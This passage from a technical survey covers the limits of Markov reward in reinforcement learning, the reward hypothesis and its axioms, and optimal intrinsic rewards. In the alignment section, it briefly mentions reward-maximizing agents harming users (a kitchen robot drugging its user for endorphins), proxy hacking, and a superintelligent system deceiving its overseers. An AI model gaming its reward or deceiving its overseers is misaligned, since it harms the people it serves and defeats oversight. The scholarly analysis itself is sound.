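The theory so far assumes that a true reward exists, even if nobody can write it down. It also assumes that this reward is a *Markov reward*, meaning it depends only on the current state and action (and, in some papers, the next state). Some goals can't be expressed in this form. Any Markov reward for such a goal is misspecified, and more data or a larger reward model can't fix that.

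### Three ways to state a task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks a Markov reward can capture in a known, finite environment. They let a designer state a task in three ways:

- A *set of acceptable policies*. A reward captures the task if every acceptable policy is optimal and no other policy is.
- An *ordering of policies*, which may leave some pairs unranked. The returns have to match it.
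- An *ordering of trajectories*, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. The discounted sums of rewards have to match it.

A designer could also specify a goal by naming only the best policy. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a Markov reward can always express such a goal if the policy is deterministic, because a reward of 0 for the actions it takes and −1 for all others makes it optimal. But this doesn't rank the other policies, so in a gridworld with a goal and a fire, an agent that walks into the fire would count the same as one that never moves.

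Abel and colleagues prove that for each of the three ways, some task has no Markov reward. A single example is enough. It has two states that alternate whatever the agent does, and two actions. Picture a cook who serves lunch and dinner in turn and chooses fish or meat each time. The designer wants variety, so the two meals should differ. Write $J(\text{fish, meat})$ for the return of always serving fish at lunch and meat at dinner. Under every Markov reward,

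$$J(\text{fish, meat})+J(\text{meat, fish})=J(\text{fish, fish})+J(\text{meat, meat}),$$

because both sides include each dish once at each meal.

The acceptable policies are the two varied ones on the left of the equation, (fish, meat) and (meat, fish). If both were optimal, the two repetitive ones on the right would also have to be optimal. A policy ordering that prefers (fish, meat) to (fish, fish) and (meat, fish) to (meat, meat) also leads to a contradiction, because adding the two inequalities makes the left side larger than the right. The same equation holds for the discounted rewards of the four possible menus for a single day, so no reward can produce a trajectory ordering that puts both varied menus above both repetitive ones.

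Abel and colleagues also consider a looser reading of the first kind of task, in which acceptable policies may have different returns as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable policy. This helps with some goals, such as requiring the cook to serve fish at least once a day. Three policies are then acceptable, and making all three optimal would make (meat, meat) optimal too. But a reward of 1 for each fish dish, with a discount factor of 0.9, gives the acceptable policies returns of 10, 5.3 and 4.7, and (meat, meat) gets 0. The looser reading doesn't help with variety, because the equation rules out that goal under both readings.

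An inexpressible set of acceptable policies can exist only in an environment with at least two states. In the three-action problem, a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the rest captures any set of acceptable policies. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) therefore overstates the theorem by implying that every finite environment has an inexpressible set.

### Always go the same way

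Another of the 2021 examples is "always move in the same direction", where any direction will do. In the environment with two rooms, the agent that flips a coin once at the start achieves this goal in every run, while the agent that stays put with probability ¾ at every step keeps changing direction. Yet the two have the same visit counts, so every Markov reward gives them the same expected return.

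Deterministic policies lead to the same conclusion. "Always go left", "always go right" and "never switch" all keep to one direction within a run, but "always switch" doesn't. Under any reward that gives three of these policies equal value, all four have equal value.

Visit counts record how often the agent takes each action in each state, but not which actions occurred together in the same run. A Markov reward therefore cannot express a preference between two policies that have the same visit counts but combine actions differently.

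### The unreached-state objection

Abel and colleagues give a second kind of counterexample. An agent starts in a left-hand state, where one action keeps it there and the other moves it to a right-hand state. The only acceptable policy stays on the left, and would take a particular action on the right if it got there. No reward can make this policy better than one that also stays on the left but would act differently on the right, because the agent never reaches the right-hand state under either policy.

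*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) rejects this example because it defines preferences between policies by the histories they produce, and these two policies produce identical histories. This seems right, since a reward computed from the whole history couldn't separate the two policies either, so the problem isn't specific to Markov rewards. A designer who cares what the agent would do on the right can model the chance of ending up there. If the agent starts on the right even one time in a thousand, the two policies have different visit counts, and the reward of 0 and −1 described above makes the acceptable one uniquely optimal.

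The objection also applies more widely than Bowling and colleagues take it. Suppose an agent in a gridworld always starts on the same square and its moves always succeed. The four straight paths from that square share no other square. A reward of 0 for continuing along one of these paths and −1 for anything else therefore makes a deterministic policy optimal exactly when it moves in a straight line. The four "always go the same way" policies then tie only with policies that differ from them on squares the agent never visits. In this version, the failure to express "always go the same way" comes only from unreached states. The failure in the two rooms is genuine because the agent can start in either one.

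The objection does not apply to the cook's task, because the cook reaches both states under every policy and the four policies produce four different menus. Bowling and colleagues accept that no Markov reward captures this task, and attribute this to the task violating one of their axioms for rational preferences. The 2021 proof uses only this example for all three kinds of task, so the theorem does not depend on the other example.

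### A test for expressibility

Abel and colleagues also show how to find a reward or establish that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, the method has three steps:

1. Compute the visit counts of every acceptable policy and of every *fringe* policy, which is an unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state.
2. Require all acceptable policies to have the same return, and every fringe policy to have a return at least $\varepsilon$ lower.
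3. Find the reward that makes $\varepsilon$ as large as possible. If the largest $\varepsilon$ is positive, that reward captures the task. Otherwise no reward does.

Returns are linear in the reward, so this is a linear program. (The rewards need a fixed range, since scaling them up would otherwise increase $\varepsilon$ without limit.)

Checking the fringe is enough because, by a standard result about MDPs, changing one state's action at a time can turn any policy into an optimal one without ever lowering the return. The optimal policy must be acceptable. Otherwise, a path to it from an acceptable policy would leave the acceptable set through a fringe policy at least as good as the policy before it, which the constraints forbid. A path from any unacceptable policy to the optimum must therefore enter the set from a fringe policy. Since the return never falls along the path, the starting policy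 is no better than that fringe policy, and so is worse than every acceptable one.

Each acceptable policy has at most $|S|(|A|-1)$ fringe neighbours. The paper counts only $|A|$, which leaves out the choice of state, but the total is polynomial either way. For orderings, "polynomial" means polynomial in the length of the designer's list, which grows exponentially with the number of states if it ranks every deterministic policy. If the reward may take only finitely many values, the problem becomes NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist.

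Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so the designer must also know the environment.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* runs the test on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no Markov reward could express some of the sets, and the share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies don't much resemble human goals, though, so these shares don't show how often a designer would run into the problem. The test is mostly of theoretical interest, since a designer who can list the acceptable policies could deploy one.

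### Several rewards with thresholds

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, asks what changes when the designer can use several rewards at once. A policy passes if its return under each reward reaches a threshold set for that reward, even if the policy isn't optimal. The designer lists finite sets of good and bad policies, and the rewards capture the task if every good policy passes and every bad one fails.

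Let $P_G$ and $P_B$ be the visit counts of the good and bad policies, and let $\mathrm{conv}$ denote all weighted averages of a set of points. Miura's conditions are

$$\text{one reward: }\ \mathrm{conv}(P_G)\cap\mathrm{conv}(P_B)=\emptyset,\qquad\text{several rewards: }\ \mathrm{conv}(P_G)\cap P_B=\emptyset.$$

Each condition is both necessary and sufficient. A reward with a threshold makes one flat cut through the polytope of visit counts, and a single cut can separate two sets of points only if no weighted average of points in one set equals a weighted average of points in the other. With several cuts, the designer can keep the good policies and exclude the bad ones one at a time, so the number of rewards never needs to exceed the number of bad policies.

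For the cook, the averages overlap because the midpoint between the two varied policies is also the midpoint between the two repetitive ones. No single reward works, but two are enough. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted number of meat dishes is 0 for (fish, fish), 4.7 for (fish, meat), 5.3 for (meat, fish) and 10 for (meat, meat). Miura's solution uses one reward of +1 per meat dish with a threshold of 2, and another of −1 per meat dish with a threshold of −8. Together they require between 2 and 8 discounted meat dishes, and only the varied policies meet this requirement.

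This always works for deterministic policies, as long as no good policy has the same visit counts as a bad one, a condition that excludes the unreached-state example. Deterministic policies are corners of the polytope, so no bad policy can be an average of good ones.

The result doesn't extend to policies that randomize. A cook who flips a coin at every meal serves the same dish twice on half of all days. The cook's visit counts are exactly the average of the two varied policies' counts, so the coin-flipper meets any thresholds that both of those policies meet. If the designer adds the coin-flipper to the list of bad policies, no set of Markov rewards, however large, can reject it while accepting both varied policies.

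### Multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal tasks

Skalse and Abate study goals that designers might have. They count a goal as expressible only if a single reward ranks all policies correctly, including randomized ones. They require a full ranking because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy.

In *multi-objective* tasks, the designer has several rewards $R_1,\dots,R_k$ and a rule for combining their returns $J_1,\dots,J_k$. Skalse and Abate prove that one reward can replace them only if the rule ranks policies the way some weighted sum of the returns does. The replacement's return would be linear in the visit counts and would depend on them only through $J_1,\dots,J_k$, which are also linear, so it has to be a weighted sum. This excludes, for example, judging a policy by the lowest of its returns. Suppose an assistant can divide its time between two users. Serving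 one user exclusively gives the other nothing, and splitting the time equally gives each of them half. Under this rule the designer prefers the split to both extremes, but a weighted sum changes linearly between the extremes, so it can't rank the split above both.

A single Markov reward also cannot express a strict priority order, such as one where safety comes first and speed only breaks ties. Such a reward would never reverse the safety reward's ranking of two policies, so by the theorem on hackable pairs it would have to be equivalent to the safety reward. It would therefore tie equally safe policies instead of ranking them by speed.

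In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) say such a priority order is needed when some outcome is so bad that no benefit justifies even a tiny increase in its probability. They show that a reward with two components, compared in order of priority, then represents the designer's preferences. Optimal policies for these rewards keep many of the convenient properties of optimal policies for ordinary rewards, which is not true when the designer maximizes one reward subject to a limit on another. In practice, a large penalty for the terrible outcome often comes close. A large enough penalty reproduces the priority order exactly among finitely many policies, but no penalty does so among all randomized policies, because two of them can differ in safety by arbitrarily small amounts.

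In *risk-sensitive* tasks, the designer would accept a lower average return for more certainty, such as a sure 5 instead of an even chance of 11 or nothing. If the whole payoff arrives in one step, the designer can reward its square root, which makes the sure option worth 2.2 and the gamble 1.7 on average. This fails over many steps because the value of another unit depends on how much the agent already has, and a Markov reward can't depend on that. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all trajectories in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. So at those discount factors, no Markov reward's return can be a risk-averse function of another's.

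In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of exactly 1. If the designer subtracts more than twice the variance from the average, the second strategy is better, but the agent must remember the first number to follow it.

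*Modal* tasks concern what the agent *could* do, as in "you should always be able to return to the start". In any one environment, an ordinary reward can express this by penalizing every state with no way back. But someone has to identify those states, and the list becomes wrong if a door on the way back gets locked. Skalse and Abate prove that, except in trivial cases, no single reward expresses such a task in all environments. They consider this a serious limitation, since the appeal of reinforcement learning is that it works in unknown environments. They sketch a workaround in which the agent learns both its main task and how easily it could return, but they have not implemented it.

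### Adding history to the state

A goal that depends on the past becomes Markov once the state includes the relevant part of the past. For the cook, splitting "dinner" into "dinner after fish" and "dinner after meat" is enough. A reward of 1 for serving the other dish at dinner then captures the task, and a cook who flips a coin at every meal earns less than one who always varies the menu. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) resolved the 2021 counterexample by constructing states this way.

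*Reward machines* add such memory systematically. A reward machine is a small automaton that changes state when certain events occur and outputs rewards accordingly. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) uses the example of a miner who has to collect metal and then reach a marketplace without stepping on a trap. The reward is 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum, so the machine's state has to record which one the miner picked up. The reward is Markov in the combined state of the environment and the machine, so standard algorithms work on that combined state.

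*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) adds memory to limit the probability that a system *ever* breaks a rule. It uses a variable that equals 1 only at the first violation, so the variable's sum over a run is 0 or 1 and its expected sum is the probability of at least one violation. Penalizing each violation would count a run with ten violations ten times.

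The number of extra states depends on how much the agent has to remember. The cook needs one, but a goal that depends on every past dish would need more than a billion after 30 meals. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) notes that the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so storing a policy that depends on the whole history soon becomes infeasible. The designer also has to know which part of the past matters. The theorem on hackable pairs also applies to the enlarged environment, so nearly every proxy for the new reward is still hackable.

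Designers can also abandon the discounted sum. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating objectives, including reward machines, formulas of temporal logic and long-run average reward. Each of these three can express some task that the other two can't. Average reward, for instance, is unaffected by anything that happens only once. The most expressive of the 17 are probably too hard to optimize in general. A designer who combines several returns to rank policies by an arbitrary function of their visit counts may need a separate reward for every transition, or 20,000 rewards for a hundred states and two actions.

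## The reward hypothesis and whether scalar reward is enough

In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal, called reward, that an agent receives. The hypothesis is only about whether reward can represent a goal, but people often confuse it with the claims that maximizing reward produces general intelligence and that it produces behaviour people want.

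Some goals cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, so the reward hypothesis can hold only under certain conditions. Bowling and colleagues aim to state these conditions exactly, not to defend or refute the hypothesis.

### Preferences that a utility can represent

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences over *histories*, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. These preferences do not mention an environment, which only determines which histories a policy can produce. The first four conditions are the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

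- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them is better.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

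Preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a *utility function*, which gives every history a number so that better lotteries have higher expected utility. We can use continuity to find these numbers. In the three-action problem, if a careful summary has a utility of 1 and a refusal has a utility of 0, then a padded summary that is exactly as good as a 20% chance of a careful one and an 80% chance of a refusal has a utility of 0.2.

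The four axioms are enough to define a reward, but a Markov reward requires another axiom. With only the four, the designer can set the reward for each step to the resulting change in the history's utility, and these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. This reward may depend on the entire history, so an agent with limited memory cannot compute it in general.

### The axiom on timing

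The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, covers what happens to a preference when the same step comes before both options. For every step $t$ there has to be a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that putting $t$ in front of two histories $A$ and $B$ multiplies the difference in value between them by $\gamma(t)$. Bowling and colleagues write this as indifference between two lotteries. With $q=1/(1+\gamma(t))$, the condition is

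$$q\,(t\cdot A)+(1-q)\,B\;\sim\;q\,(t\cdot B)+(1-q)\,A.$$

When a coin flip chooses between $A$ and $B$ and one of them must come after $t$, the designer does not care which one if $\gamma(t)=1$.

To get a reward, let $B$ be the empty history, set its utility to 0, and write $r(t)$ for the utility of the step $t$ on its own. Taking expected utilities on both sides and multiplying by $1+\gamma(t)$ gives

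$$u(t\cdot A)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(A).$$

Applying this repeatedly turns the utility of a history into a sum of rewards, each multiplied by the discounts of all earlier steps. Conversely, every Markov reward with discounts of this kind satisfies the five axioms.

The preferences also determine the discount $\gamma(t)$ for each step $t$. If it is the same number below 1 for every step, the result is the usual discounted return. If it is 1 everywhere, the result is the undiscounted sum of rewards, and if it is 0 at the step that ends an episode, later rewards don't count. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the reward $r(t)$ and the discount by comparing each step with the same step taken twice. The utility of the doubled step is $(1+\gamma(t))\,r(t)$, so dividing it by $r(t)$ and subtracting 1 gives the discount. This doesn't work when the reward is 0, and the discount can then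 be found only from sequences where something valuable follows the step.

### A hard case for each axiom

**Completeness.** Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as values that may have no common measure. Suppose the designer of a system that recommends prison sentences cannot choose between a just sentence and a merciful one. If the designer were indifferent, any small improvement to the merciful option, such as closing the case a day sooner, would settle the choice, but it would not if the two options were incomparable. A single reward assigns a number to each option, which ranks them or treats them as equally good, even though the designer made neither judgement.

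**Transitivity.** Bowling and colleagues say that no coherent goal involves cyclical preferences, which is plausible for one person but not for a group. Suppose three people rank three answers, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each person's preferences are coherent, but the majority's form a cycle, so no scalar reward can agree with the majority on all three pairs.

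The independence axiom rules out some preferences for fair procedures. Suppose a tutoring system has one free hour and two equally deserving students. The designer is indifferent about which student gets the hour, but would rather toss a coin than simply pick. Independence forbids this preference, because it implies that a lottery between two equally good options is no better than either. The designer can satisfy the axiom by treating an hour received after a fair toss as a different history from an hour received because the system picked that student, but the reward must then depend on whether a toss took place. And if designers may always describe outcomes more finely when an axiom fails, the axiom no longer excludes anything.

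A limit on an average is harder to reconcile with the reward hypothesis. Suppose a delivery robot has to make as many deliveries as possible while breaking at most one parcel per day on average. A fast route makes ten deliveries and breaks two parcels, and a slow route makes four and breaks none. If the robot goes out every day, only the slow route is acceptable. If a coin toss decides each day whether it goes out, the fast route averages five deliveries and one broken parcel, which is acceptable and beats the slow route's two deliveries. Mixing each route with the same chance of staying at home therefore reverses their order.

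The robot's best plan also changes after the toss. Before the toss, the best plan is to take the fast route if sent out. Once the robot knows that it has to go, only the slow route meets the limit. Bowling and colleagues suggest that a designer might reject independence but could hardly accept this change of plan, because the best way to continue should not depend on what could have happened but did not.

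They also argue that constrained goals of this type violate continuity, but their example is inconsistent, because it treats a history as breaking the limit when their example for independence requires the same history to be within it. The robot example shows that their conclusion is still right. Mixing the slow route with the fast one gives at least four deliveries as long as the fast route's share is at most half, and any mixture with a larger share is unacceptable. No mixture is therefore exactly as good as staying at home.

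**Continuity.** An absolute prohibition violates this axiom. Suppose any chance of some disaster, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe alternative. A careful summary is better than a padded one, and both are better than the disaster. But a lottery between the careful summary and the disaster is worse than the padded summary at every positive probability of disaster, and better when that probability is zero. The axiom requires some probability at which the lottery and the padded summary are equally good, and here there is none.

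Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying the other three axioms still have a utility, but the utility is a list of numbers compared in order of priority. Shakerinava and colleagues use a two-part reward of this kind, in which the probability of avoiding the disaster takes priority over the expected utility of everything else. They attribute its well-behaved optimal policies to the independence axiom, which the prohibition satisfies but a limit on an average, like the robot's, violates.

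An agent that obeys an absolute prohibition, however, will give up any benefit to lower the chance of disaster by one in a trillion. If nearly every action changes that chance slightly, the second number, which measures benefit, almost never affects the agent's choices. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that goals that allow no trade-offs may be less common in practice.

The axiom forbids preferences that reverse as the rewards get closer. For example, someone may prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but take the $100 when the hundredth day arrives. Under the axiom, each day of waiting multiplies the difference in value between "$100 now" and "$110 tomorrow" by a number that is never negative, so a hundred days can shrink the difference but cannot reverse it. A cook who wants a varied menu also violates the axiom, because which dinner is better depends on what was served for lunch.

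### Related systems of axioms

Bowling and colleagues built on two earlier papers. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a fixed discount cannot express some reasonable preferences. In the main example, an agent walks forever along a cliff on a low, middle or high path, worth 100, 0 and 50 respectively. It can climb down one level at a time but never up. Suppose going down to the low path is worth 80 if the agent leaves the middle path at once and 70 if it stays one step longer. From the high path, the values are 70 and 60.

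With a fixed discount of 0.9, the reward for a step along the middle path has to be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, and for a step along the high path 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. Staying on these paths forever would be worth −20 and −30, so the middle path gets the higher return, although the designer prefers the high path. The same reversal occurs at every fixed discount. If the discount can differ between the paths, a discount of 0.875 with a reward of 0 on the middle path and a discount of 0.5 with a reward of 25 on the high path reproduce all of the designer's values.

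Pitis adds three axioms to the first four. The most important is dynamic consistency, which requires that if two plans share a first action, taking it does not change the agent's preference between them. The resulting discount depends on the state and action and may exceed 1, as long as the distant future eventually counts for less and less. Economists had ruled out discounts above 1 because repeating such a step forever would give unlimited value. Pitis replies that the repetition may be impossible, just as a chess player cannot make the same opening move forever.

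Pitis also proves that, for any fixed discount below 1, some reward gives the right optimal policy with the right value. On the cliff, that reward still ranks the middle path above the high one, so an agent that never learned to climb down could end up on the worse path. This matters because, as Pitis notes, agents facing complicated goals may never find the best policy.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, add one axiom at a time to the original four, in order of increasing strength:

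| Added axiom | What it requires | Utility of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | The past never changes which future is better | Rewards, with a multiplier on everything after each step |
| Additivity | The past does not change how much better a future is either | Plain sum of rewards |
| Path-obliviousness | Only the starting and final states matter | Potential of the final state minus potential of the starting state |

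They illustrate path-obliviousness with sports. In chess or tennis only the result counts, while in gymnastics or diving the manner of performance counts too. The utility in the last row has the same form as potential shaping. Shaping does not change how policies rank in an endless discounted run, but here it determines the preference between runs that end in different places.

Bowling and colleagues prove that their timing axiom with every $\gamma(t)=1$ is equivalent to additivity. If $\gamma(t)$ may be any positive number, the axiom is equivalent to memorylessness. They state this second equivalence for any nonnegative number, but a step with $\gamma(t)=0$ makes everything after it irrelevant, while memorylessness requires the better future to stay strictly better after every step. Shakerinava and colleagues' 2025 version of memorylessness fixes this by allowing final events.

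### Whether the theorem settles the hypothesis

In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate reject the hypothesis because no Markov reward can express certain multi-objective, risk-averse and modal tasks. Their results are compatible with the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, because each of these tasks must violate one of the theorem's axioms or other assumptions. The dispute is about whether preferences that violate the axioms still count as goals.

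A defender of the four classical axioms can say that a goal which violates them is confused, although the hard cases make this less than obvious. Observed human irrationality is weaker evidence against the axioms than those cases because, as Bowling and colleagues point out, people may pursue a coherent goal badly. The timing axiom cannot be defended this way, since wanting a varied menu is rational. It holds again if the state records enough of the past. But if the state records all of the past, the reward hypothesis is true for any preferences that satisfy the classical axioms and gives a designer no help. Its practical value depends on whether a small state is enough for the goal at hand.

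Later work has moved in this direction. Abel and Ho point to methods that track the reward collected so far and can therefore pursue goals such as keeping the total within a given range. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the timing axiom to a single fixed discount.

Other authors reject the hypothesis as a starting point. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it among three assumptions that have shaped the field. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) grants that a fixed formula can combine an animal's many drives into one number, since the state can include whatever changes their weights. But it argues that drives violate independence because they work as minimum requirements. This argument succeeds if an animal needs enough water *on average*,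 as with the robot's limit on broken parcels. If it needs enough water in every run, a reward that penalizes dying of thirst expresses the requirement, provided that the state includes how thirsty the animal is.

### Whether maximizing reward produces intelligence

The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling and colleagues note that if every goal is also a reward to maximize, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made the related claim in *Reward is Enough* (2021) that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward.

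They argue that maximizing a simple reward in a rich environment requires many abilities. In one example, an agent earns a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect more, it has to recognize pebbles, find beaches and understand how tides move pebbles. Later it would benefit from persuading people to help, using vehicles, inventing new technology or founding a company. They argue that perception, language, social intelligence, generalization and imitation would arise in the same way, because each helps an agent earn reward.

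TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and objects that its only support is that the observed solutions are consistent with it. The objection has force because any behaviour maximizes some reward. For example, a squirrel maximizes a reward for doing exactly what squirrels do, but that reward doesn't explain the squirrel's behaviour. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, likewise argues that reward maximization does not explain knowledge, language or evolution.

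The more substantial claim in the pebble example is that a *simple* reward would lead a learning agent to develop these abilities. Whether it does depends on the learning algorithm and the environment. An agent that found a good beach early might never discover that a company would collect more pebbles. The theorem on preferences has no bearing on this, because a reward can represent a goal perfectly without the agent learning how to reach it. Abel and colleagues similarly asked whether reward can produce the right kind of cognition as well as the right behaviour.

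In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) agree that a single scalar reward is enough for knowledge, learning, imitation and developing a basic language. They doubt that it is enough for human language, in which a speaker may want to persuade someone without losing their trust, or for adapting to new tasks. An agent that has learned only from a single reward has no basis for adjusting when what is rewarded changes, whereas one that has learned about each objective separately can change its behaviour almost at once.

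Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Evolution selects for reproduction alone, but the animals it produces pursue food, water, safety and company. The brain may compare these on something like a common scale, but their relative values change, so food is worth more to a hungry animal. A single reward can also depend on hunger if the state includes it, which weakens this evidence. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that evolution also provides an example for the other side, because a process with one objective produced agents with many internal rewards. They reply that building several objectives into an agent is more practical than waiting for it to develop them.

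### Whether maximizing reward produces aligned behaviour

*Reward is Enough* does not claim that a reward-maximizing agent would do what people want, and Vamplew and colleagues criticize it for calling for general AI without addressing this question. The paper suggests rewards for a kitchen robot that include healthy eating, positive feedback from the user and a measure of the user's endorphins. Any of these might produce a very capable robot, but one that maximized endorphins might give the user drugs instead of cooking. Vamplew and colleagues also compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up the world's resources to make paperclips.

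Their alternative is to give the agent a separate reward for each objective and a rule for trading them off. One argument for this is that some trade-offs are not optimal for any weighted sum of the objectives. Suppose three policies earn (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. For any weights that add up to 1, one of the first two scores at least 5 and the third scores 4. But tossing a coin between the first two policies earns (5, 5) on average, which beats (4, 4) on both objectives. Since the visit counts of all policies form a convex polytope, any trade-off between average returns that no policy improves on is optimal for some weights, though other policies may tie with it. The argument therefore applies only when the agent cannot randomize, or when the designer cares about the balance within each run rather than the average.

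Their argument from human oversight doesn't depend on this geometry. In their *review-and-adjust* scheme, the agent learns a set of policies that covers every way of trading off its objectives. It follows the policy that matches current priorities, and an overseer reviews the results. If the overseer dislikes the balance, the agent switches to another policy without retraining. It can also explain a decision by identifying the objective it sacrificed and the alternative. For example, if a parrot gets loose in an automated factory, a system that tracks animal safety, human safety, product damage and output separately can recognize that it has never faced this trade-off and ask a person or shut down.

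Using several rewards instead of one has limits. Bowling and colleagues point out that any preference that several rewards can express but a single reward cannot violates at least one axiom. Shakerinava and colleagues describe methods for several objectives as harder than those for one, in theory and in practice. The factory system includes the parrot's safety only because someone thought to add it. Otherwise, the agent could sacrifice it as freely as under a single reward, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where optimization drives every omitted attribute to its minimum. A review can add the missing objective afterwards, provided that someone notices the harm and that it is reversible.

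Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, brought the dispute to readers concerned with AI alignment. In the original paper, Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness of their proposal, which is that separate objectives would not guarantee control over a superintelligent system, since it might deceive its overseers or reason in ways they cannot follow. They argue that a system with separate objectives would still be more transparent than one that maximizes a single number.

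## When an agent's best reward differs from its designer's

A designer may deliberately give an agent a reward that differs from the true reward, although the theory of misspecification treats any such difference as an error. Animals likewise evolved to find many things rewarding besides reproduction. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) asked which reward a designer should build into an agent if all that matters is how well the agent ends up doing.

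### The optimal reward problem

The designer has a *fitness* function, which scores the whole history of an agent's life and plays the part of the true return. The agent never optimizes fitness directly. It learns from a reward of its own, and the designer picks the reward whose resulting behaviour has the highest expected fitness:

$$r_A^*=\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal R_A}\ \mathbb{E}_{E\sim P}\ \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r),E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big].$$

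- $A$ is the agent, including its learning algorithm and all its settings.
- $\mathcal R_A$ is the set of rewards that the agent can compute from its observations.
- $E$ is an environment drawn from $P$, a distribution over the environments where the agent should do well.
- $h$ is the history that results when the agent spends its life in $E$ learning from the reward $r$.
- $F(h)$ is the fitness of that history.

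The formula contains two nested searches. The designer searches once for a reward that works across environments, and in each environment the agent searches for a policy that earns that reward. The set $\mathcal R_A$ includes a *fitness-based reward*, which the agent receives only for events that increase fitness. The optimal reward is therefore at least as good as the fitness-based one, but experiments are needed to find out whether it is better.

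### A small penalty for thirst

In one experiment, Singh and colleagues put an agent on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The corners differ between environments. Eating stops hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to fitness. Drinking adds no fitness, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty, and after a drink thirst has a 10% chance of returning at each step. The agent lives for 75,000 steps and learns by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward of each action in each state.

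A reward in this experiment consists of four numbers, and the researchers searched 3,240 combinations. This one gave the highest fitness:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, so the top row matters most. There, thirst lowers the reward by 0.04 per step, although the designer doesn't care about thirst. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst, and performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Some other rewards kept the agent free of thirst for much longer, but the agent then ate too rarely.

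Given enough time, Q-learning would find the best policy from the fitness-based reward alone. The penalty helps because the agent's life is short and the penalty gives immediate feedback about water, so the agent doesn't have to discover the connection through food.

### A bird with the wrong model

More time does not help an agent that misunderstands its environment. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues simulated a bird in three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of another. The bird sees a worm only when it is on the same square. The bird learns a model of its environment and plans thoroughly with it, but the model assumes that the current observation contains everything relevant, so the bird can't keep track of which corridors it has checked.

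The designer counts the worms the bird eats in 10,000 steps. The bird's reward is a weighted sum of two terms, one for eating and one for taking an action it has not taken recently on its current square.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

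With the designer's own reward, the bird does far worse than one that moves at random. It gets stuck because its model keeps predicting food where it has eaten before. The novelty term makes the bird search the corridors systematically for its whole life. Potential shaping could not have this effect, because it leaves the best policy under the bird's model unchanged, and the bird gets stuck by following that policy.

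### Limited and unlimited agents

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that these cases have a common cause. An agent limited in its planning, observations, model or learning may fail to maximize the designer's reward, and giving it a different reward can partly make up for the limit.

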